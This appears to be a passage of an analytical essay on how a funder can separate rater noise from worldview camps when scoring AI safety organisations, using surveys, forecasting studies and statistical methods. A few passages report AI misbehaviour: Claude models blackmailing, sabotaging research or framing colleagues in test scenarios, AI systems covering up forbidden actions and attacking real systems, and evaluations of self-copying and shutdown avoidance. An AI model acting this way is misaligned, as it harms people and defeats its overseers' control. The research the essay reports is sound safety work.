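Arb Research labelled many of the agendas in its 2025 review with a "target case", the level of alignment difficulty at which the agenda is supposed to help. The idea comes from a grid by the researcher Richard Ngo. Arb calls the easiest case "optimistic" in the review's methods section but "average" in the entries.

| Target case | What the world is like | Some agendas with this label |
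|---|---|---|
| Optimistic or average | A model's written reasoning is honest, deception is hard without practice, and dangerous capabilities are harder to get than alignment | Iterative alignment; monitoring written reasoning; written rules for model behaviour |
| Pessimistic | In between | Unlearning; evaluating models for covert plotting |
| Worst-case | Models commonly seek power, deceive people without practice and hide messages in their outputs | Control; reverse-engineering neural networks; evaluating whether models can copy themselves |

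Control is both a worst-case agenda and a prosaic one, because it consists of engineering around present-day models. A rater who believes alignment is very hard might therefore favour control if they think some safeguard built around today's kind of model can hold, or theory if they think none can. Raters' views on how hard alignment is and on whether prosaic methods scale are related, but neither determines the other.

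The labels indicate where an agenda is meant to be most useful, but a funder using the credence model also needs estimates of how useful it would be there and how much of its value would remain elsewhere. For example, good monitoring designed for scheming models might still catch accidents in well-behaved ones. The labels are also the reviewers' best guesses. Arb Research's team spent only about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the material, although they later asked specialists to check the draft.

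### Evidence that beliefs come in bundles

If worldviews exist, someone's answer to one of these questions should help predict their answers to others. Field looked for this pattern in a survey of AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and he drew a network linking the statements whose ratings were correlated at 0.25 or more.

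He found two bundles of belief. In the "controllable tool" bundle are the beliefs that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The "uncontrollable agent" bundle includes the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The answers also differed by profession:

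| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning can produce AI that beats the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

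The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so the column appears to describe just seven people. Most of the safety researchers Field contacted had been on the same Cambridge fellowship as him and could have picked up similar views there. The survey is much more informative about AI experts in general than about the people who rate safety grants, nearly all of whom would reject the "tool" beliefs.

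Correlated beliefs also don't show that people fall into two groups. If worry about AI varied smoothly from person to person, more worried people would still tend to agree with all the "agent" statements and less worried people with all the "tool" ones, and the network would look similar. Field didn't run a formal test for clusters. His totals also show a good deal of overlap, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

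Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry could have caused the familiarity. The relationship can also be weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with different goals will seek similar things such as survival, explained only about 5% of the variance in the belief that risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field also had people read one of four short texts, and none of them changed opinions by much. He takes this as a sign that worldviews are robust, but a brief reading and a small sample would probably have produced little change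 even if they weren't.

### Predictions and causes more than values

Evidence can change credences, whereas a conflict over values might need a compromise. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out which kind of disagreement makes up the public debate about AI. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast into conclusions and supporting premises. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and had the models find where the arguments in each pair contradicted each other. A "root" disagreement was one that would remain if the others were resolved.

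Of the 9,182 pairs compared on existential risk, 82% had incompatible conclusions. Causal beliefs made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Forecasts were the most overrepresented, since they made up only 10.7% of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure caused by a bad one.

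Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could easily miss them. The models tried to fill in the missing premises, and 42.5% of the value judgements they recorded were only implied by the speaker. The method does detect value conflicts in other debates, such as those over AI companionship, where values made up about a third of all disagreements. But Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests say in public, and people scoring grants may disagree for other reasons.

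Some causal beliefs also fall outside the credence column. The belief that theory would help if prosaic methods failed determines the 8 in the two-agenda example. Two raters with the same credence in scaling can disagree about that number as much as LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about recovery. A funder who asks raters only for their credences would miss this disagreement.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

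In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project to see whether 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it could find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events in general, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

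| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

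The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but only partly because of the arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

Participants looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Learning the answer to a good one would change people's estimates a lot, on average. For example, someone with a 25% estimate might expect to lower it to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and to raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. (Weighted by probability, the two new estimates average 25%.) One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could do things like copy itself and avoid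 shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates by around 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Most of the disagreement was about questions that won't be settled by 2030. The groups still disagreed about how long it would take for AI to far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disputes reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments. That difference in particular could affect how someone rates theoretical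 research, whatever their estimate of the risk.

For a funder, though, a big gap in forecasts need not mean a big gap in scores. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, so settling the number the groups spent eight weeks arguing about would not have changed what that person thought should be done.

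These forecasts are more than three years old. When the institute published its findings, it planned to follow them with trees of conditional forecasts from AI experts. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory, and such evidence has begun to appear. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. A sceptic could still reply that none of this amounts to a model escaping and staying free.

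### Evidence that leaves a crux open

A question close to the centre of the dispute about prosaic methods is whether alignment training carries over to situations unlike the training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Claude models were known to sometimes blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime when a fictional scenario gave them a strong motive. The team first trained an older model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

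Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked as well as training on scenarios close to the test, with a 28th of the data. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas the other training had not improved results on held-out audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training persisted after later reinforcement learning.

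That looks like good news for prosaic methods, but other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's behaviour using documents before its final stages of training. Documents that portrayed misaligned AI made the model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AI. Anthropic's Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

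These results can all be true, because Kutasov's team found both training that carried over and training that didn't, and OpenAI used a different training method on a different model. An optimist can conclude that researchers are learning which training works. A pessimist can say that developers still can't predict what a model will learn, and that the training that looks best on the test can fix the least. All the experiments used models much less capable than the superhuman systems the crux is about.

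Evidence shifts a credence more when it is much more likely in one world than in the other. Suppose two raters, with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 that prosaic methods scale, both decide that Kutasov and colleagues' result was one and a half times as likely if they do as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, each rater's odds on scaling rise by the same factor, so 0.8 becomes 0.86 and 0.2 becomes 0.27. Neither rater's ranking of the two agendas changes, because neither credence has passed the crossing point at 0.44. To reach that point, the rater who started at 0.2 would need evidence about three times as likely if prosaic methods scale as if they don't, and the rater who started at 0.8 would need evidence about five times as likely if they don't scale as if they do. One surprising training result is unlikely to be that strong, though several independent results together could be.

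Experts who see the same developments are also moving in different directions. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could make measurable progress on. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has made a similar change and now favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Christiano has gone the other way, towards full explanations of neural networks. He says that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would limit the time lost.

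### A crux that moved

At least one well-known group changed its forecasts of when AI will take over AI research a lot during 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at coding that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Progress on long coding tasks had been faster than the group expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

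Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a much earlier date for a later milestone in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*: an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now they all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, so the forecast depends partly on the crux about policy.

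A change like this can reverse a ranking even if nobody changes their mind about alignment. Suppose the theoretical agenda is worth 8 in the world where prosaic methods fail only if researchers have five years, and 2 otherwise. A rater with a credence of 0.2 in scaling and 0.7 in having five years scores it

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2) = 5.16

If the credence in five years falls to 0.2, the score becomes

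0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2) = 2.76

This rater still gives the prosaic agenda 2.8, assuming the agenda's value doesn't depend on the time available. The agenda is now slightly ahead, even though the rater doubts prosaic methods as much as before. Scores from early 2026 may therefore be out of date for reasons unrelated to the quality of the proposals.

The AI Futures authors already used similar methods, so their agreement doesn't show that the wider field has converged. They note in their August post that people disagree about how to extrapolate METR's measurements strongly enough that their predictions can differ vastly. Someone who expects the trend to flatten might accept the same data and still predict a much later date.

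### Clusters, continuum and shared error

Much of the evidence for opposed camps comes from people chosen because they held opposing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and Koçak and colleagues compared only optimists with pessimists, so neither study could have found a large middle group. Even so, the institute reported that members within each of its groups disagreed about which dangers were most likely and how likely they were. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes a field split on many important questions. Seven of its 17 respondents accepted to some degree the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. But its interviews included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so it left out one of the most distinctive sets of views in AI safety.

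Christiano doesn't fit neatly into either of two camps. He expects prosaic methods to hold up in principle, works on theory and has little hope of a long delay. If many raters are like him, a continuum along several dimensions would describe them better than camps. The two-agenda example doesn't need camps either, since a smooth spread of credences on both sides of 0.44 is enough to produce opposite rankings. "Camp" is still a useful word for raters whose scores tend to correlate, but the number of camps a funder counts may depend on where they draw the lines.

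Raters could form real clusters for reasons other than evidence. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks the most likely explanation is that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. Following them is sensible, but if everyone in a group does it, one person's mistake can spread, and agreement among ten raters may be little more informative than one rater's opinion. Shared reading, training and employers could have the same effect.

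A shared mistake is a bias rather than rater noise as defined here, because the raters would defend it on reflection. It makes a camp look more reliable, since its members agree. Whole fields can share a bias. Daniel Filan, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. By the time he spoke, they expected it to resemble a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake. If METR's estimate is right, the AI Futures authors, including the most bullish, were all wrong in the same direction about AI's effect on research. If it is wrong, they may all be wrong now, because they all updated on it.

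Track records could help separate insight from shared error. Most of the questions from the 2023 project resolve in 2030, and the results will show whether the sceptics or the concerned group predicted the near future better. The institute leaves open how much that should count towards trusting either group's forecasts for 2100. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, the results will also come too late for most of the grants they could have informed.

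## How to tell noise from worldview in a table of ratings

Suppose four raters score four organisations from 0 to 10. Raters 1 and 2 favour A and B, while raters 3 and 4 favour C and D:

| Two camps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Rater 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

On another panel, every rater has a different favourite:

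| Four favourites | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rater 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Every organisation averages 5 in both tables, and the usual measures of agreement also match. In the two-camp table, two pairs of raters correlate at +1 and the other four at −1, so the mean correlation is (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3. In the four-favourites table, every pair correlates at −1/3. The ICC is −1/3 for both tables. The two-camp scores are more spread out, but raters with four different favourites could hold their preferences just as strongly.

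Only the two-camp table has camps, and a funder can find them only by checking which raters agree with which.

### The parts of a score

The breakdown of error among science reviewers had one term for a rater's consistent reaction to a type of proposal. A worldview would end up in that term, along with any private taste. Separating the two gives

score = μ + organisation + leniency + camp-by-organisation + taste-by-organisation + occasion

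The organisation term is how far raters in general place this organisation above or below the overall average, μ. The camp-by-organisation term is how much more or less one camp likes this organisation than raters in general do. Taste-by-organisation is any other lasting part of one rater's opinion of it. Leniency and occasion mean the same as they did for science reviewers.

Rater 1's score for A is 5 plus 3 in both tables. In the two-camp table the 3 comes from the camp term, but in the four-favourites table it could reflect a lasting taste or a passing mood. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar breakdown for people who label data for machine learning, distinguishing what a labeller believes the right answer to be from how reliably the labeller expresses that belief.

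Each term needs different data:

| Term | What the funder needs to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Several raters for each organisation |
| Leniency | Several organisations for each rater, with overlap between raters |
| Camp-by-organisation | At least two raters from each camp scoring the same organisations |
| Taste-by-organisation and occasion | The same raters scoring the same organisations at least twice |

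Many funders' records would fail on the last two rows. If only one manager scores most of an application's merits, no calculation can recover the scores a manager from another camp would have given.

With the right data, the calculation is mostly subtraction. Take a large panel with two equal camps, and subtract each rater's average to remove leniency. Define the organisation term as the midpoint between the two camps' averages, so that the camp term is equal and opposite for the two camps. Suppose the remaining variance is 10, made up of 2.5 from organisations, 1.5 from camps, 2 from taste and 4 from occasion. Then the correlations are

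same rater on two occasions: (2.5 + 1.5 + 2)/10 = 0.6

two raters from the same camp: (2.5 + 1.5)/10 = 0.4

two raters from different camps: (2.5 − 1.5)/10 = 0.1

A funder would use the correlations to estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. Occasion accounts for 1 − 0.6, or 40%, and taste for 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. Camps account for half the gap between 0.4 and 0.1, or 15%, and organisations for the remaining 25%. Averaging over all pairs of raters, regardless of camp, would give a correlation of about 0.25, which is similar to the reliability of a single Norwegian science reviewer. A panel with real camps can therefore have an ordinary ICC.

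### Rating the same work twice

Having raters score the same work again puts a limit on how much of their disagreement worldviews could explain. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* treats a rater's agreement with themselves as an upper bound on the expected agreement between raters. If a funder's raters correlate at 0.25 with each other and 0.3 with their own earlier scores, nearly all the disagreement is occasion noise, leaving little for worldviews to explain. If their correlation with their own earlier scores is 0.8 instead, most of the disagreement is lasting.

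Psychologists who study taste measure the lasting part of disagreement with the "beholder index". Hönekopp proposed it for judgements of attractive faces, and *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* describes it. The index divides the variance from private taste by all the variance except residual error. In the example above, it would be (1.5 + 2)/(2.5 + 1.5 + 2), or 0.58. However, it counts a camp's shared opinion as private taste, so it would be equally high for a panel with two camps and a panel of individualists.

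*Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people respond to artworks, raises a further difficulty about leniency. A person who rates everything low may use the scale differently or may like the artworks less, so Hönekopp provided one version of the index for each reading. Similarly, in AI safety, a rater who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably give every organisation a low score, as could one who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain whatever anyone does. Subtracting each rater's average would remove the effect of these opinions along with that of leniency. This wouldn't change the ranking of organisations, but it might change how many clear a fixed threshold.

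A rater can also give the same score twice for a bad reason. Someone who dislikes reading mathematics, for example, will mark down theory in March and again in May. Rater noise is variation that the rater wouldn't defend on reflection, so a better test than consistency is to show raters their own reasons later and ask if they still accept them.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) did this with a language task. For 500 pairs of statements, four annotators judged whether one statement followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers in writing. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. Agreement among the four (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 once the researchers dropped any answer that the annotator who gave it now rejected, and to 0.69 after they also used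 the other annotators' verdicts.

The increase to 0.50 is good evidence of noise, because it came from raters rejecting their own answers. The increase to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because 92 of the 153 rejected "neutral" answers were rejected only by the combined judgment of the rater's peers. Some of those 92 were surely mistakes that the rater had missed twice. But a funder who dropped every score that most other raters found unconvincing would remove a minority camp along with the mistakes, and the remaining scores would then show high agreement.

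Chew and colleagues analysed the same data and found that the source of errors depended on how they defined an error. When they defined it as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied mostly between items, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. This result is partly circular because they identified the ambiguous items partly from the answers themselves. When they defined an error as an answer that the annotator later rejected, error rates varied almost entirely between people, and the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items. People often departed from the majority on ambiguous items and then stood by their answers. With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are rough, but a funder should expect the two definitions to diverge in the same way wherever careful raters disagree.

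Reviewers who rate the same work again after two weeks, as in the experiment with invented grant proposals, may remember their first scores. With a six-month delay, the evidence about AI may have changed enough that a different score reflects a changed mind rather than noise. Asking about the main cruxes both times would show which reviewers had changed their minds.

### Agreement within and between camps

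If the funder has some idea of which camp each rater belongs to, it can compare agreement within camps with agreement across them. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method like this for people who judge whether chatbot conversations are safe or social media posts are offensive, grouping raters by traits such as age, gender and race. A funder could instead group raters by their answers to a crux, such as whether prosaic methods will scale.

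Their index divides a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A value near 1 means the grouping makes no difference, and a higher value means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. With correlations as the measure, the four-favourites table correctly gives (−1/3)/(−1/3) = 1 however the raters are grouped. But the two-camp table gives 1/(−1) = −1, which would wrongly imply that raters agree less with their own camp than with the other. A ratio is unreliable when agreement across camps is zero or negative, and strongly opposed worldviews can make it negative. Subtracting agreement across camps from agreement within them avoids the problem, giving 1 − (−1) = 2 for the two-camp table and 0 for the four-favourites table.

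To find out whether a difference could be luck, Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. For a funder, it would go like this:

1. Calculate agreement within camps minus agreement between camps.
2. Shuffle the crux answers among the raters, leaving the scores where they are.
3. Calculate the difference again, and repeat for many shuffles or for every possible one.
4. Report the share of arrangements that give a difference at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

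Standard tests assume that the scores are independent, which is false when one rater supplies a whole row. Shuffling whole raters keeps each row intact.

Grouping raters by one attribute at a time can hide a real effect. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety judgements hardly differed by race or gender alone but did differ between combinations of the two. Cruxes could combine in the same way, since a governance agenda's value depends on whether policy can delay AI and on whether prosaic methods scale. But each extra grouping tested adds another chance of a false positive. With five unrelated cruxes and a 5% threshold for each, the chance that at least one appears significant by luck is about 23%, so the funder needs to correct for the number of tests or name the important cruxes in advance.

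Raters' judgements of each other's explanations can also show who agrees with whom. Chew and colleagues propose modelling whether one person accepts another's answer, with separate terms for how convincing the answerer generally is, how strict the judge generally is, how much the item confuses everyone, and which two people are involved. If the term for pairs is large, some people reliably accept each other's reasoning, which suggests camps. Four raters who score four organisations produce 16 scores. If they also explain each score and judge each other's explanations, they produce another 48 judgements.

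### What a small panel can show

Four raters can split into two pairs in only three ways. In the two-camp table, the real grouping gives a difference of 2 and the other two give −1, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible. Scoring a hundred organisations instead of four wouldn't lower it, because the test shuffles only the raters.

| Raters | Ways to split them into two equal camps | Lowest possible p-value |
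|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 462 | 0.002 |

A panel of three to six, which is typical of grantmaking, can't pass a 5% threshold on this test. A panel of twelve, the number who advised Jaan Tallinn in 2025, could pass easily if it divided evenly. If two disagreed with the other ten, there would be 66 possible splits, so the lowest possible p-value would be 0.015. A lone dissenter could be any of the twelve, so the p-value could never fall below 0.083, even if that person's scores were the exact reverse of everyone else's. Noisy scores will usually give p-values above these minimums.

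Asking for credences instead of yes-or-no answers helps a little. Four different credences can be assigned to four raters in 24 ways, so if the scores rise in exactly the same order as the credences, as the funder predicted, the p-value can be as low as 1/24, or about 0.04. If any scores are out of order, the p-value goes back above 0.05.

The permutation test checks whether raters' answers to the crux go with their scores, and on that question the two-camp table is inconclusive despite its neat pattern. The table is more convincing evidence that the four raters' scores are related to each other. If each rater had picked two favourites at random, there would be only a 1 in 72 chance of the four splitting into two pairs, with identical picks within each pair and opposite picks between them. Rating more organisations would quickly strengthen that evidence.

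A small panel that scores many organisations can establish that raters 1 and 2 see things alike and that raters 3 and 4 see them differently, but not why. The pairs might also differ in employer, age or country, and with four people almost any trait has a fair chance of matching the split. Attributing the split to a belief about prosaic methods requires more raters.

### Factor analysis and cultural consensus

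A funder who doesn't know which camp each rater belongs to can use factor analysis to look for a few hidden dimensions that would account for the correlations between raters. A common first step is to calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation that one dimension accounts for, and together they add up to the number of raters.

For the two-camp table, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so a single dimension accounts for all the variation, with raters 1 and 2 at one end and raters 3 and 4 at the other. For the four-favourites table, they are 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 and 0, so three dimensions matter equally, as unrelated tastes or noise would produce. The method distinguishes the tables without any information about what the raters believe.

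*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a related method for a harder problem, in which an ethnographer asks people questions about their culture without knowing the answers or how much each person knows. The model estimates both at once. It works because people who know the shared answers tend to agree with each other, and people who guess don't agree with anyone in particular. For example, if two people's answers correlate at 0.8 and 0.5 with the shared answers, their answers should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

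A panel of AI safety raters may have more than one set of shared answers. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extended the model to several groups by adding a third factor, the correlation between the groups' shared answers:

correlation between raters = (rater 1 with own camp) × (rater 2 with own camp) × (camp with camp)

If the two raters above belonged to camps whose shared answers correlate at −0.5, their own scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.2. The number of large eigenvalues suggests how many camps there are. In simulated data with three groups of 15 people answering 30 questions, Anders and colleagues found three large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop.

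However, counting large eigenvalues can mislead when camps are exact opposites or when they mostly agree. The two-camp table has only one large eigenvalue because exact opposites lie along a single line, so an analyst has to look at the raters' positions on that line to see the two groups. If two camps of six perfectly consistent raters mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.9 between the camps' scores, the eigenvalues would be 11.4 and 0.6, and ordinary noise could easily hide the smaller one.

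A more serious risk is fitting the single-culture version to a panel with two camps. The model would take its "correct" answers mainly from the larger camp and give the smaller camp very low competence estimates. A funder who weighted raters by those estimates would be weighting them by how closely they agree with the larger camp. In this literature, "truth" means what a group shares, which Anders and colleagues contrast with the ground truth that forecasters want.

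### The same economists, with and without camps

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether a panel of leading US economists divides into camps. The University of Chicago regularly asks the panel's members whether they agree with statements about economic policy. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the answers to 80 questions and concluded that the panel had no camps, only some idiosyncratic individuals. Several kinds of cluster analysis failed to find two or more groups of roughly equal size. Gordon and Dahl also picked out questions on which free-market and interventionist economists might be expected to differ, and found no sign that some people consistently took one side (p = 0.70).

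In *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) analyzed the same panel's answers to nearly 200 questions. They used principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and found a dimension running from support for free markets to support for government intervention. It explained only about 10–12% of the variance, but the first dimension explained less than that in every one of 1,000 random shuffles of the data.

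Differences in method explain much of the conflict. Cluster analysis looks for clumps of people with gaps between them. Van Gunten and colleagues found no gaps, because a sizeable group of economists was in the middle, but economists who favoured a higher minimum wage were still more likely to think the 2009 stimulus had been worthwhile. They call this alignment, and distinguish it from polarisation. AI safety raters could well be aligned in the same way, with many people like Paul Christiano in between. A funder who ran only a cluster analysis would then wrongly conclude that the disagreement was noise.

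The evidence for alignment seems stronger, because the alignment reappeared when Van Gunten and colleagues compared an earlier and a later period. For the 31 economists active in both, positions on the main dimension correlated at 0.85. A second dimension looked statistically significant in each period, but positions on it correlated at only 0.41, so the researchers didn't trust it. Even the main dimension left nearly 90% of the variance unexplained, so Gordon and Dahl were right that most of the differences are idiosyncratic.

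The questions also affected how much disagreement could appear. Many had textbook answers, and on 30% of all the questions nobody took the side opposite the most common view. A funder whose raters score only widely admired organisations will also find mostly agreement and little sign of camps. To detect camps, it has to include organisations that people disagree about.

### Asking about cruxes and scoring conditionally

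A statistical pattern among the scores doesn't reveal what the raters believe. The funder can ask them about the cruxes on a separate form, preferably before they see any proposals. Otherwise, a rater who has just given a theory group a 9 may report whatever credence makes the 9 look reasonable.

The credence-times-value model predicts which scores should differ and in which direction. In the earlier example, the prosaic agenda scored 1 + 9p and the theoretical one 8 − 7p, where p is the credence that prosaic methods scale. A rater whose credence is 0.1 higher should score the prosaic agenda 0.9 higher, the theoretical one 0.7 lower, and an agenda worth the same in both worlds no differently. A generous rater would score all three higher. Writing down such predictions in advance makes the test much harder to pass by luck than a test for any difference between optimists and pessimists.

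Even if raters' beliefs predict their ratings, the beliefs may not have caused the ratings, since people may adopt beliefs that favour organisations they already like or work for. A more direct approach is to collect conditional ratings, which are scores that raters give on the assumption that a crux has a stated answer. For example, a survey might include the question, "How valuable would this organisation's work be if prosaic methods scale? And if they don't?"

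Suppose that organisations A and B are worth 10 if prosaic methods scale and 0 if they don't, and that C and D are the reverse. Raters 1 and 2 give scaling a probability of 0.8, and raters 3 and 4 give it 0.2. Raters 1 and 2 then score A at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and raters 3 and 4 score it at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. The same calculation for B, C and D reproduces the two-camp table exactly. If all four raters were asked to assume that prosaic methods scale, they would each give A a 10. The six-point gap would disappear because they agree on what A is worth in each case and disagree only about how likely prosaic methods are to scale.

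Real conditional scores would still contain leniency, taste and occasion noise, so the funder should check whether the gap between camps shrinks, without expecting it to disappear. The funder can also calculate the overall score that a rater's credence and conditional scores imply, and compare it with the score the rater actually gave. If the implied score for an organisation is 8 and the actual score is 5, something other than that crux accounts for the three-point difference.

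If the gap doesn't shrink, the disagreement isn't necessarily noise. The funder may have asked about the wrong crux, or the raters may agree about how likely each world is but disagree about what would help in it. Some people also find it hard to reason from an assumption they consider absurd, and may base their scores on the world they expect without saying so.

The gap between camps could also shrink just because raters who answer several questions about each organisation think about it for longer, which reduces careless differences. A funder can check for this by also asking for scores conditional on something that shouldn't matter to the disagreement, such as the organisation moving to a different city. If the camps converge as much on that question as on the crux, the crux doesn't explain the smaller gap.

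### Discussion before a second score

Letting raters talk and then score again can remove disagreements that come from missing information. One rater may not have known that the lead researcher had left, or two raters may have understood "scale" differently, as Christiano and his commenter did. Disagreements that come from worldview should be more likely to remain after discussion, as the forecasters' did in the 2023 project.

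Agreement after a discussion is much weaker evidence that the earlier disagreement was noise, because people also change their scores to conform. A funder with enough raters could copy the design of the mock NIH panels by splitting the raters into two mixed groups, having both discuss the same organisations, and collecting private scores before and after. If raters are responding to new facts, scores in both groups should move the same way. If the groups converge on different answers, the convergence mostly reflects who spoke most persuasively in each group.

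If there are too few raters to form two groups, the organizer could circulate factual corrections without names or scores and ask for new scores before anyone meets. Score changes before the meeting would come from the corrections, and later changes would come from some mixture of argument and social pressure.

### Other explanations for a cluster

Two groups of raters can differ consistently for reasons that have little to do with their views on how AI will develop, such as reading the scale differently. Anders and colleagues model two simple forms of this, in which a person shifts every answer up or down or stretches the differences between answers. Neither affects a correlation, so the tests above still work. But if half the raters score whole agendas and the other half score the next grant, they could look like two worldview camps. Better statistics won't fix that, so the form has to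 specify which of the two to score, or ask for both.

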